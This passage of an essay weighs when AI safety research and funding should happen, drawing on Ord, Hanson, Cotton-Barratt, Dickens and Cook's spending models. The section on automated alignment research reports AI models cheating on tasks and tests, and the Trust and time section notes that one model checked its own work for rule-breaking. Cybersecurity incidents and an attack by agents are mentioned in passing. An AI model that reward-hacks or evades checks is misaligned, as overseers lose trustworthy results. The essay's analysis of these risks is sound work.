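Amodei also wants Congress to legislate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles, which include testing, third-party evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that such AI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a more advanced model help with research on future models,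 except for safety work, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Even if each 60- to 90-day wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining one year would take four to six generations of models.

UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. A few days earlier, the company had suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the pace of development. A published number would be harder to dispute than most warning signs, but nobody knows what value would indicate danger. As of early December, neither company's proposal was law.

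Even if Amodei got his extra two years, they would only partly make up for a late start. On Toby Ord's forecast, a five-year programme that begins in year 7 has a 50% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and postponing that arrival by two years would raise the chance to about 59%. A programme that begins now has an 80% chance without the delay and a 90% chance with it.

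## Which work to do early and which to leave until later

Some work is much more useful if it begins early, while other work will be easier and better targeted in ten years, so a funder who has decided to start now still has to choose what to fund. People who want to wait are mostly thinking of one task, making a machine safe before anyone has designed it.

### Mars, jet engines and the year 1500

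Andrew Ng made his remark about Mars in February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas" from those of the time. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". In a written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he adds that nobody has landed on Mars yet.

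Ng claimed both that AGI was distant and that nobody could do anything useful about it. As evidence that it was distant, he pointed to translation software, which had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. Language models have since improved so much at translation that this example is no longer convincing. His second claim doesn't depend on the example, because if AGI needs ideas that nobody has had, a safety engineer has no machine or plans to examine.

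Ng repeated the comparison in March 2017, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). In June 2023, after talking with Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had begun to warn about AI, he called on AI scientists to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have. He still doubted that AI could cause human extinction.

Fortune (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, comparing today's worries about AI to someone asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" The turbojet hadn't been invented, so nobody could have answered, yet jets became extremely reliable. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says people haven't begun to solve the problem of AI safety because they "don't even have a good design" for a superintelligent system. He expects developers to test such systems carefully, just as nobody would have put a thousand people on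 an untested transatlantic jet.

The magazine's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. Airlines could learn from crashes because no crash could kill everyone. LeCun answers that testing would reveal AI's faults before they became catastrophic, but this is true only if a system behaves the same in tests as in use.

The history of jets supports LeCun's argument for waiting when safety work depends on the engine's design, but not when it involves building institutions. Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, ran his first engine in 1937, and jets began carrying airline passengers in 1952. An engineer in 1930 could have learned very little about how turbine blades fail. But a 1926 US law already required the government to certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and officials later did the same for jets.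 LeCun hasn't waited for a finished AI design to propose safety measures. He suggests hard-wiring objectives into future AI so that it cannot produce an output that violates them, and he compares writing these guardrails to writing laws for people.

Robin Hanson makes the fullest case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects many competing companies to improve AI gradually, and people to deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an entire firm or army could do more damage, but owners and governments already guard against coups by human managers and generals. People have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they worked. Those details don't exist yet for future AI, and money saved and invested now will pay for more analysis once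 they do.

In his AI Impacts interview, Hanson applied the same reasoning to training researchers, saying that people should build a field "just before you want to use a field". He also worried that years of public alarm would lead people to dismiss the danger as fearmongering by the time it became acute. He made an exception for AI that arrives all at once.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes another of Hanson's comparisons, with people in 1500, who could have done little to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations. It accepts that the comparison has some force but denies that it fits AI today. One difference is that nobody in 1500 had a weak atomic bomb to study. Researchers can now study language models that millions of people use, so they can get the experience with concrete systems that Hanson asks for, at least for dangers these models already show.

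Someone can also expect superintelligence fairly soon and still want to delay regulation. The policy writer Dean Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that it had an 80–90% chance of arriving within twenty years. But he would wait until the problem was clearer, because heavy rules written too early could lock in a bad outcome. This is a serious objection to early laws that prescribe a particular technique, but a much weaker one to requirements to report accidents or let inspectors in, which governments can revise as they learn.

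### Ord's reasons to do some work early

Toby Ord agrees with the sceptics about research on specific dangers, but thinks other work should come first. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, he calls the main reason for delay nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the less clearly people can see what it will look like and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might discover that policy or another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

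Ord gives four reasons to do some work early. Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not, and the earlier this happens, the less work is wasted. Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, which people can use for longer if they gain them early. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, through investment, fundraising or recruiting. He was least sure about the fourth reason, the need to start early enough on work whose steps must be done in order.

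He thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Returns like that can't continue indefinitely, because a movement eventually runs out of people who are easy to interest. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Ord found it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If both guesses are right, an hour spent on recruiting did over a hundred times as much good as an hour spent on a specific technical problem. But he had no data for either figure, and both depended on the expert forecast he used, which put AGI 25 to 35 years away.

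In 2026, his median forecast is that transformative AI will arrive in only twelve years. An hour of work saved until year 12 therefore has a 50% chance of coming too late. If research in year 12 were still ten times as valuable as research today, the saved hour would be worth, on average, five times as much as an hour spent now. Early arrival alone is therefore not enough to rule out delay. But a danger twelve years away should be easier to see than one thirty years away, so the tenfold advantage of waiting has probably shrunk too.

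### Why a new field needs some real research

A field that only recruits people and plans future research may not attract many good researchers. Ord acknowledged in 2014 that a movement would be extremely hard to maintain if its work stayed too abstract for long. He also thought some early research might be necessary to find out whether the danger was credible, and to earn enough academic respect for mainstream scientists to join. In each case, he valued early research mainly for the later work it made possible.

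Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk he gave at Stanford while he worked at MIRI, asked how a year of safety research now compares with a year close to the arrival of AGI. He thought many safety researchers considered the later year five or ten times as important. Even so, an organisation that wants experienced people later has to give them something to do now, and they may as well do the best safety research they can.

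Shlegeris took the case for waiting seriously. He argued that people don't need a research programme to make sure that a spaceship to Mars carries enough food, because they already have a strong reason to pack it. He also struggled to name anyone who had usefully solved a technical problem twenty years before the solution was needed. He could think only of encryption that resists quantum computers, and he suspected that cryptographers had worked on it because they enjoyed the mathematics.

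Shlegeris's main reason for starting anyway was that two kinds of work don't require knowing what AGI will look like. One is to solve an easier version of the problem. Suppose somebody gave you an infinitely fast computer on a USB stick. Shlegeris didn't know how to use it safely to develop a drug for a particular disease, and real AI could only be harder to use safely. A solution might partly carry over to real systems, and failure to find one would be a warning.

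The other early task is to learn how to design for safety before construction begins. If engineers had to build an operating system with no security flaws for a satellite carrying nuclear weapons, some of their first decisions would make its security far easier or harder to prove. They would need to know which ones before writing the software.

Shlegeris gave a 70% chance that thinking ahead could do any good. He also mentioned that it might do harm, because some people thought MIRI's years of strange-sounding arguments on the internet had put respected machine-learning researchers off the subject. Unconvincing early work could make it harder to recruit researchers when the work becomes urgent.

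His own career is a small piece of evidence for building a field early. He went on to lead Redwood Research, and in 2023 he and his colleagues published *AI Control*, which tests ways to get useful work out of an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The paper studied language models, unlike MIRI's early research, but he had already spent years on the problem by then.

### What became of the agendas of 2014 to 2017

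We can check these arguments against two research agendas from this period. MIRI's Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the first in 2014, and MIRI later named it agent foundations. They didn't know how a superintelligent machine would work, so they asked questions that would apply to almost any design. How should a machine reason about a world that contains the machine itself? How should it judge the probability of a mathematical statement that it hasn't had time to prove? How can it trust a successor more intelligent than itself? How can people build a machine that doesn't resist correction?

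MIRI's best-known result, *Logical Induction* (2016), was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It advanced the theory, but AI companies don't appear to use it to train or test language models. MIRI's work on machines that accept correction had more influence. MIRI called such machines "corrigible", and Anthropic uses the word when it sets out how its model Claude should behave. But Anthropic tries to produce this behaviour through training and doesn't use MIRI's proofs.

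The second agenda was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities. They chose problems that researchers could already study in machine-learning systems, and used a cleaning robot to explain them:

| Problem | Example with a cleaning robot | Use once language models became the main design |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase to clean faster | Little use of the proposed penalties for changing the surroundings |
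| Reward hacking | It covers a mess instead of cleaning it up | A standard term, and a common fault in models that write code |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check every decision it makes | A major research topic, still unsolved |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Little use for models that learn from text, more for agents that act on computers |
| Distributional shift | It learned in an office and now works in a factory | Routine tests on situations that were absent from training |

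The descriptions of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lasted better than the proposed solutions. Many of the solutions were for agents that move around a small simulated world, which is not how language models learn. But Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked on the agenda, also worked on the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. That paper addressed part of the oversight problem because people no longer had to check every action.

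The most important part of the oversight problem, training AI to do work that people can't judge reliably, remains open. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports minimal progress on it. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, so reward hacking persists even though researchers have named it and described it clearly.

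The researchers who wrote these agendas have since become more worried about running out of time. In January 2024 MIRI said that safety research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough and that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei's request for an extra year or two came from the same worry. None of them has concluded that the work should have started later, but people who spent years on it are unlikely to reach that conclusion.

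This record counts against the idea that the most general research should come first. MIRI's questions applied to more designs than the questions in *Concrete Problems*, but fewer of MIRI's answers have been used. Shlegeris had said that a safety solution should never rely on specific facts about how machine learning works, because those facts might not hold for smarter systems. The techniques that companies use today do rely on such facts. MIRI's theory may still matter for systems much more capable than today's, but its researchers had nothing to test it on. Describing a problem early seems to have been worthwhile if the description applied to many designs and researchers could also test answers on a system they already had.

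Two agendas are a small sample, and it is hard to know what would have happened without them. Anyone training a chatbot in 2022 would have noticed it cheating, even if no paper had described the problem in 2016. The agendas probably contributed most through the people who worked on them, as we would expect from Ord's argument about growth.

### Leaving the research to AI

A newer argument for deferring safety research is that AI will soon do it for much less money. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether language models could help align themselves by testing Claude on the problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A larger study followed in August.

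In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, reward hacking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, they had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on a small open model. Each copy read the earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then shared the result with the other copies and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

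The score combined three to five public tests, and a method had to improve on all of them to score above zero. The copies could not see the test questions or use a stronger model to teach the small one. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also held back one test for each fault and never mentioned it to the copies.

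The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers attempted. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals averaged 20%. The best human proposal did much better than that average, and Claude's method outscored it by only 20%. Claude could also learn from about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't test their ideas before submitting them. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

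Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five copies for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The $960 doesn't include the cost of the computers that trained the small models.

In a further test, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% closed by the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can align the next, but the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's capabilities index, about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Sonnet was also working directly to improve scores on the audit that Chen and colleagues used for the comparison.

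The study gives surprisingly good support for doing some work early. Claude could improve its methods only because people had already defined the faults and built tests for them. On flattery, 98% of its methods built on a technique that human researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in one run, Claude closed 21% of the gap, down from 29%. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that research published now could make automated researchers more effective later.

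### Trust and time

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI help with safety research could mislead people even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe has no clear standards of success, unlike writing code or proving a theorem, and human judgement on it may be wrong in a consistent direction. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Scientists usually discover their mistakes by building on them until something fails, but if the mistake is to release a dangerous AI, the failure could be catastrophic.

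A particular concern is combining evidence that shares a hidden weakness. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous goal (the figures are invented). If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance that one false assumption invalidates all five, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 1 in 50. A reviewer who checked each test separately might never find that assumption.

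Chen and colleagues' study has a weakness of this kind, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, checked the code for rule-breaking and reviewed suspicious records. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported, but a trick that Opus 4.8 couldn't recognise would have escaped all the checks. Test scores can also miss serious faults. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

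Even if AI help with safety research is trustworthy, it may come too late to use. Chen and colleagues chose faults that show up in quick tests, so Claude could try many ideas. They expect some harder faults to appear only when an AI works alone for days, and warn that safety may then improve more slowly than ability. If each of 150 attempts took three days to test, five at a time, the search would take three months instead of two days.

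AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up the development of AGI too. Suppose safety takes four years of research and then two years to pass a law, and AGI is six years away, so the work would finish just in time. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the safety research takes about five months and AGI arrives in about seven, but the law still takes two years and comes almost two years too late. So anyone who plans to leave the research to AI has a stronger reason to start now on the steps that AI can't shorten.

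### A rule for sorting the work

A task should go early if it consists of stages that must follow one another, if its results would be useful under many designs, or if it will make later work more effective. A task should wait if it depends on the details of a system that doesn't exist yet. Applied to the work discussed here, the rule gives:

| Task | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train people who can supervise others | Now | It takes years and increases later work |
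| Pass laws on inspection and accident reports | Now | Legislatures are slow, and the rules fit many designs |
| Define dangerous faults and build tests for them | Now | Human and AI researchers can both use the tests |
| Learn how to check research done by AI | Now | People need this before they can rely on the research |
| Compare many training methods for a known fault | Later | AI will probably do it more cheaply |
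| Design guardrails for an unknown kind of AI | Later | Nobody can test them |

Many projects include some tasks to do early and others to leave until later, so a funder should divide each project accordingly. In the hypothetical eleven-year programme for detecting hidden goals, the director could recruit her team and begin work on the law now, and leave most of the broad testing to AI.

For tasks that the table doesn't settle, a rough calculation helps. Waiting is worthwhile only if

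```
productivity later     chance of finishing in time if work starts now
------------------  >  ----------------------------------------------
 productivity now      chance of finishing in time if work starts later
```

On Ord's forecast, a five-year project has an 80% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and a 50% chance if it starts in seven years. Each hour of work would have to become more than 1.6 times as productive to justify the delay. Cheap AI labor could easily raise productivity that much for running experiments, but probably not for negotiating a treaty. This calculation applies to money, which can be saved for later. A researcher can't save her labor, as Wei Dai pointed out to Hanson, but she can use it now on a task that is best done early.

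Whether AGI's design is still unknown depends on when it arrives. If it comes within five years, it will probably be a descendant of today's language models, which makes research on their specific faults urgent. LeCun calls these models an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI. If he is right, much of that research will be useless for AGI, but AGI will probably also take longer to arrive, which leaves more time to study the new design. A funder who is unsure can pay for research on language models in case AGI comes soon, and for training, tests and institutions in case it doesn't.

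## How fast to spend when the date is unknown

A funder who knows what she wants to pay for still has to decide how much to spend each year. If she spends too slowly, AGI may arrive while most of the money is unspent, but if she spends too fast, she may have little left by the time researchers know what to study. Estimates of the best rate run from nothing to about a third of the fund each year.

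### Direct work and growth

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 estimate that work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable came from one of two models in the same paper. In both, Cotton-Barratt uses S for AI that arrives soon, within twenty years, and L for AI that arrives later, in the fifty years after that. If extra work helps only directly, its value for S relative to L is

```
v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)
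```

Here p is the probability of arrival in the period, n is how useful today's work would be, allowing for nearsightedness, and r is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. The r terms are inverted because, with logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. His colleagues' median estimates give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

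The other model assumes that work attracts more work. Suppose the total grows by a fixed percentage every year and somebody adds 1% to it today. It will then be 1% larger than it would have been whenever AGI arrives, and a 1% increase is worth the same at any date. One researcher-year is a larger percentage of a small total than of a big one, so what matters is h, the work people have done so far:

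```
v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)
```

The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work relevant to late arrival as to early arrival. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so on this model, work aimed at late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt chose models that err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

Toby Ord's 2026 curve gives roughly a 60% chance of arrival in the next twenty years and 24% in the fifty years after that, so p(S)/p(L) is about 2.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give about 33% and 45%, a ratio of 0.73. The table keeps the 2015 value of 1.5 for n. For r and h, it uses both the 2015 median and an invented alternative. The alternative for r is 3, because the field would no longer be tiny if the technology arrived early. The alternative for h is 1/3, because much of the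 work since 2015 has been on systems that already exist.

| Forecast | Direct value, r ratio 10 | Direct value, r ratio 3 | Growth, h ratio 3 | Growth, h ratio 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 medians | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Expert panel | 11 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.24 |
| Ord | 38 | 11 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

With present forecasts, direct work should prepare for early arrival, whichever of these figures is used. For growth, the answer depends on how much past work counts towards each case, which nobody has measured.

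Twenty years is also too long to be much use to a funder now, and Cotton-Barratt invites readers to move the boundary. If "soon" means the next five years and "later" means the fifteen years after that, Ord's curve gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving soon and a 40% chance of arriving later, a ratio of 0.5. If the total amount of safety work grows by 25% a year, close to the technical field's recent rate, 7.5 times as much work will have been done by year 12 as by year 3. For direct work, this favours preparing for early arrival by a factor of 0.5 × 1.5 × 7.5 = 5.6. For growing the field, later arrival is favoured by two to one if past work has been equally relevant to both. So a funder has some reason to pay for research in case AGI comes soon and for recruitment in case it doesn't, much as Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2015.

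### Dickens's case for saving

These ratios don't determine how much to spend in total. Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of charitable giving, models this decision in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, all donors who care about AI safety share one fund. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research would make it safe. If they have funded too little research by the time it arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend the remaining money on other good things, and their welfare is the logarithm of what is left.

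The best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. Once the median arrival date is within a few decades, the donors should spend about 30% of their capital per decade, or 3% a year. If the median date passes without AGI, they should spend more slowly.

| Median arrival | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | At most 3% a year |
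| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens calls this a toy model. He built it to check whether shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster, since people have poor intuitions about compound growth. In the model, shorter timelines do justify faster spending, but the spending rate doesn't rise above 5% even when the median arrival date is only ten years away.

A reader of Dickens's essay asked in the comments what would happen if the scarce resource was people. Dickens adapted the model by supposing that the field has 1% of the labor it will probably need, that recruiting makes it grow by 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI is 2050. Under these assumptions, everyone should recruit and do no research until 2050, because a field that grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to become a hundred times as large. But this plan has an even chance of leaving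 the world with no safety research when AGI arrives. It also assumes that a field can keep attracting good researchers for decades without doing any research, which Ord doubted.

### Cook and Corlouer's case for spending more

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%.

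In their model the funder pays for research and for influence over AI developers. Leaving out influence, the core of it is

```
yearly change in money     = r × M − x
yearly change in research  = x^0.3
chance of success          = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R − R₀)))
```

M is the money in the fund, r its rate of return, x the amount spent that year and R the research accumulated so far. The constants l and R₀ express how hard safety is. The last line traces an S-shaped curve, so a little research barely helps, a moderate amount helps a lot, and beyond that more adds little. A computer then searches for the spending in each year that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates. These are the average yearly rates it found for 2022–2030:

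| Difficulty of safety | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The ranges are there because Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for those cases. If safety is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder does best to save until she can afford enough research to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, she has no time to save. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% with hard safety and a 2050 median. (These are relative gains, so a 39% gain takes a 20% chance to about 28%.)

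Cook and Corlouer also considered a fire alarm, a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. If she could spend a tenth of her money in the last six months, the chance of success was 36% higher than with no alarm. If she could spend a fifth of it over the last year, it was 56% higher. In the model, a funder who is counting on an alarm should spend more beforehand rather than save her money for it. This is because they assume that research in the last months depends mainly on what people have already learned, so doubling the money spent on research in that period adds only about 3.5% to its output.

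Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks a similar question about how an AI company should divide its computing power among customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In his baseline, safety research should get a larger share early, at customers' expense. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. These results come from a calibrated model, but they suggest that the case for early spending applies beyond charitable money.

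### Why the recommended rates differ

Most of the gap between Dickens's rates and those of Cook and Corlouer comes from a few assumptions.

Dickens's model gives value to the money donors have left after AGI arrives safely, while Cook and Corlouer's model counts only the chance of success, so unspent money is worth nothing. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value, and the best plan in that draft was to spend far more each decade than in the later version, and in some conditions to spend the whole budget at once.

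They also disagree about whether research can be rushed. Dickens assumes that donors can turn any sum into research immediately. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending ten times as much in one year produces only about twice as much research (10^0.3 ≈ 2), whereas spreading the money evenly over ten years produces ten times as much. A funder who believes this has to start early, because she can't make up for lost years later. The serial work described earlier supports Cook and Corlouer on this point, though their exact figure is a guess.

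The need for influence over AI developers is another reason not to wait. Cook and Corlouer assume that a funder loses half of its influence in less than three years, and that new influence could eventually cost fifty times as much as in 2015.

These percentages are also less aggressive than they look, because they are based on the assumption that the fund grows by 20% a year at first. At that growth rate, a funder who spends 12% in a year still ends it with more money than at the start. The best rate is lower if the fund grows more slowly.

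In a later addition, Cook ran the model with uncertainty about nearly all the inputs instead of a single guess for each. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The constant rate is close to Dickens's 5% for a ten-year median, so the results of the two approaches differ less than the headline figure of 35% suggests. But Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

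### Guesses, outside research and other funders

Cook and Corlouer's model has around forty inputs that users can set. Cook chose the values himself and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". His 90% range for the yearly loss of influence is 14% to 95%. The results are therefore best read as showing whether each assumption raises or lowers the spending rate.

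To estimate how much money was available, Cook counted about $32 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. More than half of it was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed weeks later, in November 2022. The main model allows for good and bad rates of return but not for suddenly losing half the money. Such a risk is a reason to spend faster, or at least to keep savings in several places.

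Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it treats research that other people fund. One funder's schedule hardly matters if universities and companies do most of the necessary work anyway, and the model needs no correction if they do almost none. The cases in between are difficult, and they matter most to people who expect AGI late, because other funders then have longer to contribute.

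The economist Philip Trammell also objected that the calculation works only for someone who controls the whole safety budget. When there are several independent funders, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose two foundations both want a $50 million testing institute to exist. Each would rather the other paid for it, so both may save their money and the institute never opens. If one instead funds everything promising this year, the other does more good by saving. Cook replied that funders who share a goal behave enough like one actor for the model to be useful. That was more plausible in 2022, when one or two donors dominated the field, than it is now.

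Trammell also found an error in the treatment of the fire alarm. The model raises spending to one power before the alarm and another during it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. With Cook's inputs, switching from millions of dollars to dollars makes research before the alarm 63 times as large, but research during it only twice as large. The gains of 36% and 56% are therefore unreliable. The rates in the table above don't have this problem, since they assume no alarm.

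### What a better forecast is worth

If the best spending rate depends so much on the arrival date, a funder might want to pay for better forecasts first. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate what she would gain, comparing a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date, then correctly switched to the earlier one and adjusted her spending, raised her chance of success by about 40%. One who correctly moved from the earlier date to the later one raised it by about 20%.

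These gains go to a funder who was confident in the wrong forecast and becomes confident in the right one. When a funder's confidence in either forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, she gained almost nothing. If a funder is sure of the later date but sees a one in ten chance that a study would correctly reverse her view, the study would improve her chance of success by roughly 4% on average (a tenth of 40%). That could justify a large research budget, but most forecasting work changes people's confidence by a few points at most.

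Cook is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. His examples show larger gains for people who wrongly expect AGI late, but he writes in his analysis that people who wrongly expect it soon have more to gain, especially if safety is hard. Either way, he thought funders in 2022 were spending less than they should have even under the later forecast. They could therefore spend more without first settling the date.

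### Whether effort counts most if AGI comes soon

Some people go further and say that safety workers should plan mainly for very early arrival, even if they think it less likely than not. They rely partly on the reasoning in Cotton-Barratt's direct model. They add that AI would probably be more likely to take over if it arrived very early, because society would have had less time to prepare.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues for concentrating on the near term. He puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He argues that in many of the cases where the leading company hasn't solved alignment by then, only a pause or a drastic slowdown within the next six to twelve months would avert a catastrophe. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that can't produce results that quickly, and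 that they should instead lobby California's government or press the AI companies to slow down. He thinks they should also lobby the federal government if there is a disaster about ten times as severe as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) disputes the general argument. It uses "leverage" to mean the good that someone's work would do if AGI arrived at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. A later date gives people more years to recruit, raise money and work out what to do. And the benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one.

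To estimate this, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, both researchers at Forethought, considered the full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They asked how likely civilisation would be to reach a nearly ideal future if AI did not take over. Taylor's estimates were as follows, each assuming that the conditions above it hold:

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
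| No tiny group seizes nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

Forethought gives 14% for the last cell, but Taylor's figures multiply to 16%. MacAskill's totals were far lower, at 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, but he also put 2035 highest. They worried more about a small group seizing power if the date was 2027, and more about authoritarian governments having greater influence if it was 2045.

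On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. Lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case therefore does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can begin immediately can probably lower the risk by at least that much more in the early case, so they should work on early arrival. It thinks funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because new organisations take time to absorb large sums. Work to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover seems to matter most if AGI is more than ten years away.

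Taylor and MacAskill say the earliest date could easily have come out ahead if they had made their estimates on another day. A funder also has to multiply leverage by probability. If they think arrival around 2035 is one and a half times as likely as arrival by 2027, the 1.3 to 1.5 rises to roughly 2 to 2.3. But since Forethought wrote, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, which should have raised the probability of the earliest case. Jurkovic's advice is convincing for someone who can influence an AI company next month, but much less so as a plan for a large endowment, because a billion dollars can't buy a pause and would be hard to spend well in six months.

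### What funders spend now

Spending has risen steeply since Cook and Corlouer called it too low. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organisation was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

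Many of the estimates for private funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
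| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| All listed, including smaller funders | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

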